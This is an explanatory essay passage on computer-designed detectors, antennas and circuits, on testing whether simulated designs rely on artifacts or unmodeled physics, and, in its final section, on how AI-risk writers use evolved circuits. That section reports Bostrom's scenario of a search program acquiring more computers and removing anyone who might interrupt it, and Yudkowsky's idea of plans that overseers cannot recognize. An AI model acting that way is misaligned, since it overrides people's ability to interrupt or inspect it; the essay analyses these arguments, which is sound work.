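Varying the test doesn't help designers who can't afford to run even one. Nobody will build a detector with arms several kilometers long just to find out whether a strange layout works. Designers who have only a simulation can still try to explain how a design gets its score, then check whether the explanation relies on independently established physics.

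### What the detector measures

A gravitational wave stretches space slightly in one direction and compresses it at right angles. Each of the two detectors at LIGO, an American observatory, splits a laser beam between two four-kilometer arms that form an L. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. The returning beams normally almost cancel, but this change lets a little more light reach a sensor.

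The size of a gravitational wave is its strain, the change in length divided by the length. A more sensitive detector can pick out a smaller strain from the noise. Strain is inversely proportional to distance, so a detector twice as sensitive can observe the same kind of event twice as far away, and therefore in eight times the volume of space.

Part of the noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at irregular intervals (shot noise), and they also push irregularly on the mirrors (radiation-pressure noise). A stronger laser makes shot noise matter less and radiation-pressure noise matter more.

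### Searching a grid of mirrors

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X*, April 2025) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. The program starts from a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter or a one-way device called a Faraday isolator, surrounded by four mirrors. Lasers and sources of "squeezed" light, which has less quantum noise in one property and more in another, feed the grid from three sides. A mirror that transmits all light has no effect, so the program can add or remove parts by changing continuous settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these settings.

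The program, Urania, scored each candidate with Finesse, an established simulator of such detectors. It ran 1,000 optimizations in parallel, each following the slope of the score, and simplified good designs by removing parts that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Krenn and colleagues scored the sensitivity at 100 frequencies. They did so because, when they used fewer, the program placed very narrow resonances exactly at the scored frequencies, much like the bumps on Drela's airfoils.

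They compared the results with Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO, both as its designers specified it and after tuning more than 50 of its settings for each target:

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over original Voyager | Largest gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 | 4.0 |
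| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 | 5.3 |

The last column shows the benefit of the new layouts alone, if the tuning got close to Voyager's best. These are peak values. The average gain was only 1.6 for supernovae, but it was 4.1 for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, which could raise the number of observable events by a factor of 68.7.

Krenn and colleagues published the designs in an online "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo". The paper repeatedly gives the number of designs as 50, but its breakdown by target and its plot of the collection each add up to 59.

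### Finding the mechanism

Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything" and that understanding the result took months. To simplify the designs, the researchers first set each mirror to its highest or lowest transmission and kept the change if the sensitivity barely dropped. They removed spaces between parts in the same way, replaced some short cavities with single mirrors, and optimized what was left. They then looked for groups of parts with a recognizable function.

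In the broadband design, two 36-watt lasers feed the arms from their far ends, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser at the corner. This arrangement looks odd, but when Krenn and colleagues replaced it with Voyager's arms, the response to a gravitational wave was the same. They note that Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, had proposed a similar one decades earlier.

The improvement at low frequencies comes from a three-kilometer filter cavity that the light passes through afterward. Krenn and colleagues identify this as a form of variational readout, a method of reducing quantum noise that Jeff Kimble and four coauthors analyzed in 2001. Quanta Magazine seems to refer to the same idea in reporting that the design "probably" uses principles Russian physicists worked out decades ago.

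A few lines of algebra show how the method works. At any one frequency, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the quantum fluctuations in the amplitude and phase of the light entering the detector, each with an average square of 1. The amplitude fluctuations push the mirrors, whose movement adds to the phase fluctuations. In a simple detector, the outgoing light has

$$b_1 = a_1, \qquad b_2 = a_2 - K a_1 + \sqrt{2K}\,\frac{h}{h_0}.$$

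Here $h$ is the strain of the wave, $K$ is the strength of the radiation-pressure effect, and $h_0$ is the "standard quantum limit", the lowest noise that an ordinary readout can reach at that frequency. An ordinary readout measures $b_2$ alone, and its noise power, expressed as strain, is

$$\frac{h_0^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K} + K\right).$$

But $b_1$ records the fluctuations that pushed the mirrors. If the detector measures the combination $b_2 + K b_1$, the terms in $a_1$ cancel and the noise power falls to $h_0^2/2K$. The correct combination depends on frequency because $K$ does, and the filter cavity provides it by shifting the phase of each frequency by a different amount.

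At low frequencies, both $K$ and $h_0^2$ grow as $1/f^2$. The noise of the ordinary readout therefore grows as $1/f^4$, while the noise of the variational readout levels off. The simulated broadband design behaves like the variational readout. The design's quantum noise stays finite as the frequency approaches zero, and amplitude fluctuations hardly reach the readout at any frequency.

A later abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* says that the analysis uncovered "entirely new physics ideas". This seems too strong for the broadband design, because its main ingredients were already in the literature and only their combination is new. The earlier work makes the design easier to trust. Kimble and his coauthors derived the cancellation without Finesse, so the gain is unlikely to be an artifact of that program.

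The explanation also makes evidence from other machines relevant. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, notes that LIGO began using a 300-meter filter cavity in 2023. This is evidence that a long filter cavity can do this kind of filtering in a real observatory, though it doesn't test variational readout, because LIGO's cavity acts on squeezed light going into the detector.

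### Changing a named part

Someone who knows many optical tricks can probably find one that resembles some part of any complicated layout. A resemblance becomes evidence when it predicts what will happen if a particular part changes. Krenn and colleagues made several such changes in simulation:

| Design | Proposed mechanism | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | Light returning from the filter cavity creates a weak resonance | Seal the cavity so that no light returns | Sensitivity at 30 Hz is worse by a factor of 1.4 |
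| Supernova | Light moves 10-gram mirrors, which amplify the signal | Make all mirrors infinitely heavy | Signal is about 1,000 times smaller, noise only slightly smaller |

The supernova result is the more convincing. Infinitely heavy mirrors can't move, so the amplification must disappear if it depends on their movement. But Krenn and colleagues present these results as analysis, and a prediction written down beforehand would have been stronger evidence.

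Tests inside a simulator can show which mechanism a simulated design uses, but not whether that mechanism is real. In topology optimization, for example, a designer could attribute a checkerboard's calculated stiffness to the squares being joined at their corners, and correctly predict that separating the corners would destroy the stiffness. That explanation would also reveal the fault, because real corners of zero width can't carry the force. Evidence that the mechanism is real therefore has to come from outside the simulator, such as from Kimble's algebra or a laboratory experiment.

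Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Thompson first thought that his tone discriminator compared delayed copies of its input. His later dissection ruled this out, but explained the discriminator only partially. The broadband detector also has two explanations. Caltech Experimental Gravity attributes its gain to an internal cavity with "negative dispersion", which partly cancels the frequency-dependent delays in the arms, widening the range of frequencies the detector can observe. The page's explanation of this design doesn't mention variational readout, which appears only in a note on Kimble's paper in the reference list.

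At least one of these accounts is incomplete, unless the page describes a different one of the seven broadband designs. Variational readout fits the published curves better, because most of the improvement is at low frequencies, where radiation pressure dominates, and canceling delays in the arms should mainly help at high frequencies. Making the mirrors infinitely heavy would be a good test too, because it sets $K = 0$. Variational readout would then have nothing to cancel, so its advantage should vanish, while an advantage from delays in fixed cavities should remain.

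The explanations also apply to simplified designs, which can differ from the best-scoring ones. The simplified neutron-star design is half as sensitive as the original. If sensitivity is halved across the whole band, the expected number of events falls by a factor of eight.

### Losses, tolerances and other noise

The search assumed that each optical element loses as little as 5 parts per million of the light, roughly the best that current technology allows. The algebra of variational readout indicates where larger losses would hurt. Lost light takes some of the signal with it, and new quantum noise replaces it. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the light disappears before the sensor, the noise power becomes

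$$\frac{h_0^2}{2K}\left[1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,(1+K^2)\right].$$

At a frequency where $K$ is 10, a total loss of 1 percent doubles the noise power. Losses are most harmful at low frequencies, where the method's potential gain is largest. Light also bounces many times inside a filter cavity, so a small loss at each mirror adds up.

The search also left out thermal noise from the mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated it for the simplified designs, it was "unacceptably high" in those with short cavities. They re-optimized these designs with a minimum path length of 5 meters instead of 10 centimeters, because longer cavities allow wider beams, which average out more of the coating's motion. Even so, they say the broadband design needs better coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies.

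Caltech Experimental Gravity's page describes the calculation differently. It says that the score included coating noise and that this noise stays below the quantum noise in all three designs. It also lists laser fluctuations among the effects not yet included, although the paper says the calculation included them. The paper is probably the better guide, since it gives its assumptions in much more detail.

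According to both sources, much remains to be added. The page lists thermal motion of the mirror suspensions, fluctuating gravity from nearby masses, noise from the alignment controls, and unstable interactions between light and mirrors. The score included seismic noise for only some of the designs in the Zoo.

Other noise can hide most of an improvement in quantum noise. Suppose that the two are equally large in the old detector, and a new layout makes the quantum noise 4.2 times smaller. The total noise then falls by a factor of only

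$$\sqrt{\frac{1+1}{1/4.2^2+1}} \approx 1.4.$$

Something similar may explain why Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that these ideas would have made the existing LIGO 10 or 15 percent more sensitive, far less than the factors in the paper. The article doesn't give the basis for his estimate.

Manufacturing errors are another concern. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, found that changing one setting can alter a design's calculated properties by up to ten orders of magnitude. In a real detector, operators could compensate by adjusting the lasers and the squeezed light. When Krenn and colleagues randomly changed every parameter by around one part in 1,000 or less and then allowed such adjustments, the designs lost sensitivity but did not become useless.

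Finesse has a good record. *A Polarization-Decomposed Method for Simulating Inhomogeneous Birefringence in Laser-Interferometric Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used tools for analyzing the optics of LIGO and of the detectors in Germany, Italy and Japan. But those detectors have conventional layouts, so its success with them is weaker evidence that it accurately models 10-gram mirrors inside nested cavities. In *A matter of perspective* (2025), the developers of Finesse explain how tiny height variations on a mirror's surface distort the light. The search left out such distortions by treating the light as a single, perfectly shaped beam. Krenn (2025) describes a faster simulator that closely follows Finesse and treats light as plane waves, so it can't show the effect of these distortions either.

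Later searches have also relied on simulation. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Finesse and then checked its designs in Finesse. This method found better designs within hours than direct optimization found in five days. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to improve the search procedure. In one of their detectors, the contributions of three optical branches fell almost to zero, a change they call "physically interpretable". This simplifies the layout, but knowing which branches are idle doesn't explain how the others detect a wave.

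Caltech Experimental Gravity says nobody has built any of Urania's layouts. It suggests that a small prototype in Caltech's 40-meter laboratory could test the main physics of one layout.

### Whether a design must be understood

Some engineers would say that a trusted simulator and a successful measurement are enough. NASA accepted the ST5 antenna on that basis. Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of search to succeed: a very large space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. They do not list understanding the result as a condition. LIGO has tested an AI algorithm that controls its mirrors, and reports that it reduced their motion 30 to 100 times more than traditional methods alone. Engineers can measure a controller's effect on the observatory directly and remove the controller if it misbehaves, so they need an explanation less.

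In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that new tools for interpretation will be "essential for understanding and exploiting" unconventional detectors. One reason is that an explained idea can be used elsewhere. Krenn told Scientific American that once his team understood a solution from an earlier program, they could generalize it immediately. Understanding also helped with the broadband detector. Locking its two separate lasers together precisely enough may be too hard, but because the researchers knew what the lasers were for, they could propose splitting the beam of a single laser instead.

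Most of Urania's designs don't yet have such an explanation. The paper works through three of the designs in detail, and Hanks reported on the news site The Debrief that many of the tricks remained baffling.

A design can also be explained first and then tested by experiment. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a program to design an experiment that entangles two photons with no shared past. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that the layout was so unfamiliar he was convinced it was wrong. His team then confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it should work. In December 2024, a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked.

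The value of an explanation depends on how much a measurement costs and how closely the test resembles actual use. An antenna is cheap to build, and a test chamber can check nearly everything it has to do, so knowing the purpose of each bend would add little. A kilometer-scale detector can be measured only after most of the money has been spent. Knowing the mechanism can help the builders decide what to try first on a small scale. For the broadband design, they could add known losses after the filter cavity and see whether the noise rises fastest at low frequencies, as it should with variational readout.

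## How a designer can tell which kind a design is

Explaining a strange design usually takes a lot of work, so a designer should try easier tests first. The best first test depends on whether the search scored the design in simulation or on hardware, because a high score in simulation can come from simulator artifacts, and a high score on hardware can come from unmodeled effects.

### The order of the tests

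In both cases, the designer should first check that the design does its intended job, because it may have scored well by doing something else. The accidental radio would have failed this check in a shielded room, where it would have had nothing to amplify.

Next, the designer should check a design from a simulation for artifacts. If the search used a surrogate, the designer should first run the full simulation. The designer can then compare the result with a proven bound if one exists, rerun the simulation with smaller elements or time steps, and finally try a second solver, an order that starts with the check that takes the least work.

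If the score holds up, the designer should write down the model's predictions, including some for quantities that the search never scored, then build the design and measure it. If the measurements disagree with the predictions, the cause may be an artifact that the earlier checks missed, a real effect that the model lacks, or a mistake in building or measuring. Adding a suspected effect to the model and recalculating often helps find the cause, as it did with the weakest of the printed columns.

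A design from a hardware search may owe its score to the measuring instrument, as the Bell Labs oscillators did, though not to a simulator, so the designer should measure it again by a different method. The transplant test comes next, since another copy of a chip is usually cheap and the test takes minutes. The designer then tries to reproduce the behavior in a simulation that contains only the effects in the designer's model. If the simulated design works, those effects are enough to produce the behavior. If it doesn't, either the simulation is poor or the real design uses an effect outside the model, and the designer may have to remove parts or rebuild the design to find out which.

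The costs in this table are rough estimates for something the size of a circuit, an antenna or a bracket:

| Test | Cost | What it can detect | What it misses | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven bound | minutes, once someone has derived it | artifacts that give an impossible score | wrong scores within the bound | checkerboard |
| Finer mesh or smaller time steps | hours of computing | artifacts of coarse calculation | errors in the equations | checkerboard |
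| Second solver | days of work | artifacts of one program | errors that both programs share | TDRS-C antenna |
| Measuring quantities that the search did not score | a prototype and a test bench | artifacts, missing physics, errors that cancel | whatever nobody measured | crooked-wire antenna |
| Transplant | another copy, minutes | unmodeled effects peculiar to one copy | anything the copies or their surroundings share | iCE40 oscillator |
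| Changed conditions | hours to weeks | unmodeled effects that vary with those conditions | conditions nobody thought of changing | soldering-iron oscillators |
| Reproduction in a simulation | days to weeks | unmodeled effects | cases where a wrong simulation happens to agree | tone discriminator |
| Removal of parts | minutes per part, weeks for a full dissection | unmodeled effects that act through particular parts | effects from outside the design | tone discriminator |
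| Rebuilding in other components | days to weeks | unmodeled effects that belong to the original material | which property of the material matters | tone discriminator |
| Explanation | weeks to months | any of the three classes of effect, if outside evidence supports it | errors in a plausible but wrong account | broadband detector |

The transplant test and the test under changed conditions measure how fragile a design is, which is not quite the same as whether it depends on an unmodeled effect. An oscillator based on beats, for example, uses only modeled effects but may fail on a second chip. A circuit that uses an unmodeled effect common to all chips of its type would pass the transplant test. To classify a design properly, the designer has to compare a real object's behavior with a model's prediction.

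### Two cases with the answers hidden

Suppose a designer receives the bent-wire antenna ST5-3-10 and knows only that a search scored it in NEC4. The score covers the antenna's gain and its match to the cable at both required frequencies, so it measures how well the antenna does its intended job.

Conservation of energy provides a bound. Averaged over all directions, the gain of an antenna can't exceed 1. The band between 40° and 80° off the axis covers a fraction

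$$\frac{\cos 40^\circ - \cos 80^\circ}{2} \approx 0.30$$

of the sphere, so the gain can't exceed 1/0.30, or about 5.3 dBic, everywhere in that band. Lohn and colleagues give this antenna's gain as 2 to 4 dB over a wide range of angles, which is possible. The antenna also remained acceptable when they replaced the infinite metal plane with one of the spacecraft's real shape. A second solver would be a sensible next step, but their paper doesn't report one.

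The designer then builds the antenna and measures it. The gain meets the requirement, but the VSWR is slightly too high, so a careful designer would correct the suspected fault in the test equipment and measure again. The plots also include directions that the search never scored. Within about 20° of the axis, the gain drops steeply. The antenna's four-armed symmetry alone implies this drop, so it is a weak test of NEC4, but it does show that the antenna behaves as electromagnetic theory requires outside the range for which the search selected it. The designer would conclude that the antenna depends on modeled effects but would still have some doubt about the impedance match.

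Now suppose the designer receives the tone discriminator, knowing only that a search scored it on a chip. An oscilloscope confirms, independently of the scoring circuit, that it works. Moving it to another region of the chip lowers its score by about 7 percent, and heating or cooling it shifts its changeover frequency. But ordinary circuits without a clock also vary from chip to chip and with temperature, so this could still be a delicate design that relies only on modeled effects.

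The designer can distinguish the two cases by comparing each object with a model. The antenna's model correctly predicted that it would meet its gain requirement, but no available model of the discriminator can tell the tones apart. The circuit never works in simulation. A poor simulation of an ordinary circuit could fail too, so the designer also rebuilds the discriminator from separate chips, and this version fails as well.

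### What a passed test is worth

A transplant test rarely settles the matter, but Bayes' rule shows how much it should change a designer's mind. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a circuit depends on an unmodeled effect. Suppose also that 95 percent of circuits that use only modeled effects pass a transplant test, and that 30 percent of the others do. After a pass, the probability that the circuit depends on an unmodeled effect is

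$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.06}{0.82} \approx 7\%.$$

After a failure it would be 78 percent. The designer should decide what counts as a pass before running the test, since a 7 percent loss of score could be read as either a pass or a failure.

The result also depends on the starting probability. After a search like Thompson's, which left circuits free to use any property of the chip, 80 percent might be more reasonable than 20. One pass would then lower it to 56 percent.

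It might seem that a second chip would reduce the risk as much as the first. That would be true if the two results were independent, but tests on one bench share a room, a power supply and an instrument. Suppose a quarter of the circuits with an unmodeled dependence rely on something in the room, such as a nearby computer, and so pass on every chip there. The other three quarters rely on one particular chip. For 30 percent to pass overall, about 7 percent of these chip-dependent circuits must pass on a new chip. Starting again from 20 percent, the probabilities are:

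| Tests passed | Probability that the circuit depends on an unmodeled effect |
|---|---|
| One chip | 7.3% |
| Two chips on the same bench | 6.6% |
| Two tests with independent results | 2.4% |
| One chip on the original bench, another in a different building | 0.8% |

The last row assumes that one in ten of the room-dependent circuits would still work in the other building. Testing a second chip on the same bench barely lowers the figure, because most of the risky circuits that passed the first test rely on the room. A third or fourth chip on that bench wouldn't lower it further.

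An early test is more efficient if it changes many things at once, including the chip, the power supply, the instrument and the building. If the circuit passes, the designer has ruled out many dependences together. If it fails, the designer can restore the original conditions one by one to find the cause.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

A wrong model can also match a measurement, because two errors may cancel in the measured quantity. Suppose a designer wants to optimize a printed plastic bracket and first needs the stiffness $E$ of the plastic. The designer prints a strip, measures how far it bends, and chooses the value of $E$ that makes the model match. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls such an adjustment calibration. The designer doesn't know that the printer makes everything 6.3 percent thicker than the drawing.

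A strip's resistance to bending is proportional to $E t^3$, where $E$ is the plastic's stiffness and $t$ is the strip's thickness. A strip 6.3 percent thicker than drawn therefore resists bending about 20 percent more, since $1.063^3 \approx 1.20$. The designer attributes the extra resistance to the plastic and gets a value of $E$ that is 20 percent too high. The model now predicts bending correctly for any strip of that drawn thickness, and further bending tests on such strips will confirm its predictions.

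But resistance to stretching is proportional to $E t$. The model overstates this by a factor of

$$\frac{1.20}{1.063} \approx 1.13.$$

If the search replaces strips that bend with strips that stretch, the score is based on a stiffness 13 percent higher than that of the real strips. The original agreement between model and measurement could not reveal this, because a single kind of measurement shows only the combined effect of the two errors. Measuring another quantity, in which the errors combine differently, can separate them. Here the designer could weigh the bracket, which would be about 6 percent heavier than the model predicts.

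Topology optimization makes this change of regime likely, because frames with little material usually work best when their members stretch or compress. A match at the starting design therefore doesn't guarantee a match at the final one.

### Standards for testing models

Engineering standards address this problem by considering how many quantities agree and over what range of conditions. NASA wrote its standard, now NASA-STD-7009B, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The standard distinguishes verification, which checks that a model meets its specification, from validation, which checks how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Verification should catch most simulator artifacts, including rounding errors and elements that are too coarse, but missing physics usually shows up only in validation.

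The standard rates validation on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 0 means there isn't enough evidence to judge. Level 1 requires only that the model's concepts suit the problem. The higher levels require comparisons:

| Level | Source of the measurements | Range of the tests | Quantities that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a similar system | some points within the range of use | some of the important ones |
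| 3 | the real system in representative surroundings | a significant part of the range of use | all the important ones |
| 4 | the real system in its operating surroundings | the whole range of use | all |

A more detailed simulation can take the place of measurements, but only if it has itself reached the level in question.

Level 4 gives the best protection against canceling errors, since errors that cancel in one quantity are unlikely to cancel in every quantity under all conditions. It is also hard to reach, because a model with 40 adjustable parameters, as many as Drela gave his airfoil, has about a trillion combinations of highest and lowest values. Any practical set of tests leaves large gaps, and the best-scoring design may lie in one of them. Designers who validate a model for an automated search should therefore test some of the best-scoring designs the search finds.

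NASA also rates how well a proposed use matches earlier ones. The top rating requires a use nearly identical to previous uses and within the region where the model has agreed with measurements. A strange design will often miss that rating, sometimes without good reason. For example, NEC4's accuracy depends on the length, thickness and spacing of the wires, and a crooked antenna may be ordinary in all three. NASA (2025) has since revised the accompanying handbook and added guidance for AI models, which should be relevant to neural-network surrogates.

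The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a family of standards on the same subject. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) sets out how to judge a model's accuracy for one variable at one test point. The designer subtracts the measured value $D$ from the simulated value $S$ and compares the difference with the combined uncertainty:

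$$E = S - D, \qquad u = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}.$$

The three terms under the root are the uncertainties from the numerical calculation, the model's inputs, and the measurement. If $E$ is several times larger than $u$, the model almost certainly contains an error. If $E$ is smaller than $u$, the test is too imprecise to show an error of that size. For example, suppose a simulation predicts a part will reach 80 °C, the measurement gives 77 °C, and the combined uncertainty is 4 °C. The designer can't tell from this test whether the model is wrong.

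ASME (2026), an overview of the family, describes a newer standard, VVUQ 20.1, that combines such comparisons across several variables, places or times, which a designer worried about canceling errors would need. It also describes a standard for medical devices, under which the amount of evidence should depend on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. A designer can use the same principle to decide how many of the tests in the table are worth running. A strange bracket may need only a load test if it will hold up a bookshelf, but nearly all of the tests if it will go in an aircraft engine.

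### Rules that keep a design inside its model

Designers can avoid many of these tests if they allow only designs that a reliable model covers. Clocked digital logic is the strongest example. Its feedback loops all pass through registers, memory cells that accept a new value only when the clock ticks, and each signal must reach the next register in time:

$$t_{\text{register}} + t_{\text{gates}} + t_{\text{setup}} \le T.$$

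Here $T$ is the time between ticks, $t_{\text{register}}$ is how long a register takes to output its value, $t_{\text{gates}}$ is the delay through the gates, and $t_{\text{setup}}$ is how long the value must hold steady before the next register accepts it. If $T$ is 1,000 picoseconds and the other three times are 100, 750 and 50 picoseconds, the path has 100 picoseconds to spare. Software checks every path, assuming the slowest gates the manufacturer allows for at any permitted temperature and voltage. It also checks that no signal arrives so early that it disturbs the previous value.

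When all paths pass, the designer can treat the chip as zeros and ones at each tick. A program called a formal equivalence checker can then use logic to determine whether a modified circuit does the same thing as the original. It gives both circuits the same inputs and connects each pair of matching outputs to a gate that outputs 1 if they differ. It then looks for an input that makes any of these gates output 1, or for a proof that none exists.

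A proof covers every input without trying them one at a time. For example, the expression "($a$ and $b$) or ($a$ and not $b$)" always equals $a$. If $a$ is 0, both halves are 0, and if $a$ is 1, one half must be 1, so $b$ never matters. By combining many such steps, a checker can sometimes verify circuits with far too many inputs to test exhaustively. It isn't guaranteed to finish, and circuits that multiply numbers are notoriously difficult.

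Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models suggest changes to computer code, automated tests score the results, and an evolutionary algorithm builds on the best ones. The system proposed a rewrite of part of a circuit of this kind, an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices in Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are chips made for AI calculations. The new version removed bits that the circuit didn't need.

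The product of two four-bit numbers is at most 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in eight bits. If a circuit has a ninth wire for the product, that wire always carries 0, so removing it saves space without changing any answer.

Google DeepMind says that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" that confirm the circuit still works correctly, and that Google integrated this one into an upcoming TPU. DeepMind doesn't name the methods, but formal equivalence checking is the standard way to confirm this. TPU designers confirmed the change was correct, and other design software independently found the same saving later in the process. The example is therefore better evidence that the checking works than that the search is inventive.

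A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. The update doesn't say how engineers verified that circuit or whether it was the one from 2025. If the circuit follows the rules of clocked logic and has passed an equivalence check, its counterintuitive form is no reason to doubt its outputs, and the designers wouldn't need to understand why its gates are arranged that way.

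The proof covers only what the circuit computes. If the original circuit contains a mistake, an equivalent one will contain it too. Speed, power consumption, interference between wires and dips in the supply voltage all depend on the physical chip, so designers leave margins for them and test finished chips. The same division applies to software. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles each program it generates and keeps only high-scoring programs that give correct results. A correct program should remain correct on another chip, but a program that is fast with one chip and compiler may be slow with others.

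The proof is also useless unless the circuit follows the clocking rules. An equivalence checker would have marked two of the tone discriminator's ancestors as equivalent, although only one of them responded to pulse length.

In mathematics, exact arithmetic can similarly protect against numerical artifacts. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a new upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve improved the search program, which used ordinary computer arithmetic and so rounded numbers. The researchers then converted the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything from those. Logarithms generally can't be written as fractions, so the researchers replaced each one with a fraction that erred on the safe side. Rounding errors therefore can't have made the certified limit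 look better than it is.

### An effect that never varies

If an effect is equally present in every test but absent in use, no test can reveal that a design depends on it. Suppose a search tests circuits on chips in a building whose rooftop radio transmitter is always on. The designer tries the winning circuit on other chips, at other temperatures and in other rooms of the building. If the circuit needs the transmitter's signal, it will pass every time, then fail when a customer installs it in another town.

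Testing in another town would expose this dependence, but nearly all tests share some conditions, such as air and gravity. With a good model, the designer can remove a condition from the calculation even when it would be difficult to remove from the laboratory. For example, the ST5 team measured its antennas in air, while the satellites used them in a vacuum. Air slows radio waves by about 0.03 percent, so removing the air shifts the antenna's response by roughly 2.5 MHz at 8,470 MHz, far too little to matter for this kind of antenna. The designer of the tone discriminator can't calculate how a vacuum would affect the chip, and would have to test it in one.

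## The distinction in arguments about advanced AI

Several writers on the risks of advanced AI use the evolved circuits as a warning. A program that changed bits at random came to rely on effects its makers had never considered, and these writers argue that a far more capable system might do the same in ways nobody could list in advance or recognize in a proposed plan. The circuits are good evidence that searches use overlooked effects, but much weaker evidence about capable planners, because Thompson's and Layzell's searches involved no understanding of the effects they used.

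### How the writers use the circuits

Yudkowsky (2015) names the general idea in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the website Arbital. An agent (here, a program that chooses actions to reach a goal) is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or predict precisely what it can't do. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable in its moves on the board, but the beginner knows that it won't knock the board over. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategies can draw even against a perfect player. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the player can't turn some transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. This is evidently an allusion to the accidental radio.

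Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* also lists the radio among ways to win a real game of chess, along with bribing the opponent and swapping the pieces. The article gives at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people, would be uncontainable unless its options were about as limited as those of a machine that only reports what is provable in standard set theory. The article includes no calculation for this number, and its text includes the label "work in progress".

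Some physical effects apparently can't be used to control anything, such as the slight gravitational effect on the Moon of a pebble thrown on Earth. The evolved circuits had a similar limit, because selection could act only on effects large and steady enough to change the score.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the circuits to answer a proposal to make powerful AI safe by building it as a tool that does only what people program it to do. He replies that people want AI for problems they don't know how to solve, so they would give the program a criterion for success and let it search for a solution. The search might find a solution that nobody intended, and any harm would be the same whether a person or the program carried it out. The program might also plan how to search, and that plan could begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might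 interrupt the search.

Bostrom argues that searches find unintended solutions, citing evolved circuits such as the tone discriminator and the radio, as well as an experiment on flour beetles. Researchers selected whole groups of beetles for small population size. The beetles evolved the lower fertility and slower development one might expect, but also more cannibalism.

The beetles are a different kind of case because biologists knew about cannibalism and the selection did not exclude it, just as the lens specification did not exclude a lens 20 meters thick. The two circuits are better evidence about unmodeled effects, although only the discriminator did its intended job.

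Bostrom also writes of circuits that "sensed" whether an oscilloscope or a soldering iron was connected. Bird and Layzell reported that the circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the equipment, which shows that the circuits depended on it, not that they detected it. The radio has since become a standard example for general readers, and How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* calls it a particularly useful case study for people who aren't AI experts.

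### Testing the argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A strong search considers options that its designers did not.
2. Some of these options work through effects outside the designers' model.
3. A list of foreseen dangers may therefore omit the one that matters.
4. People who inspect a proposed plan may not see what it would do.

Nearly every case of automated design supports the claim about overlooked options. The ST5 antenna is one example, and it relied on no unmodeled effect. The search doesn't have to be intelligent. Yudkowsky notes that a program can be unpredictable because it searches a region that people find difficult, even if it is less competent overall. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

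Whether a search can use effects outside the model depends on where its score comes from. An AI system that learns from the results of its actions in the world can be rewarded for using unmodeled effects, as Thompson's search on the chip was. One that learns only in a simulator can be rewarded for using the simulator's artifacts, but not for using physics the simulator leaves out.

Layzell took a precaution against mains hum, but circuits could still pick up signals from computers, which shows the weakness of lists. Shielding the board would have blocked both the hum and the computer signals he hadn't thought of.

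The circuits provide less evidence about inspection because nobody asked reviewers to judge them in advance. The closest case is two ancestors of the tone discriminator that had the same logic diagram, though only one responded to pulse length. A reviewer could not have told from the diagram which one would work, but could have seen that it had feedback loops without a clock and concluded that the digital model did not apply.

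Yudkowsky's own example of failed inspection is an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution without an explanation or a demonstration. That person doesn't know how pressure affects temperature. For air that changes pressure quickly, without exchanging heat,

$$\frac{T_2}{T_1} = \left(\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)^{0.286},$$

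where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $p$ the pressure. Air at 27 °C reaches about 306 °C when a pump squeezes it to ten times its original pressure. If it then cools to 27 °C outdoors and expands again, its temperature drops to about −118 °C, and it can cool the house. (Household units use a fluid that condenses and evaporates, with less extreme temperatures.) Without this relation, the sketch shows only a machine that pumps something around a loop.

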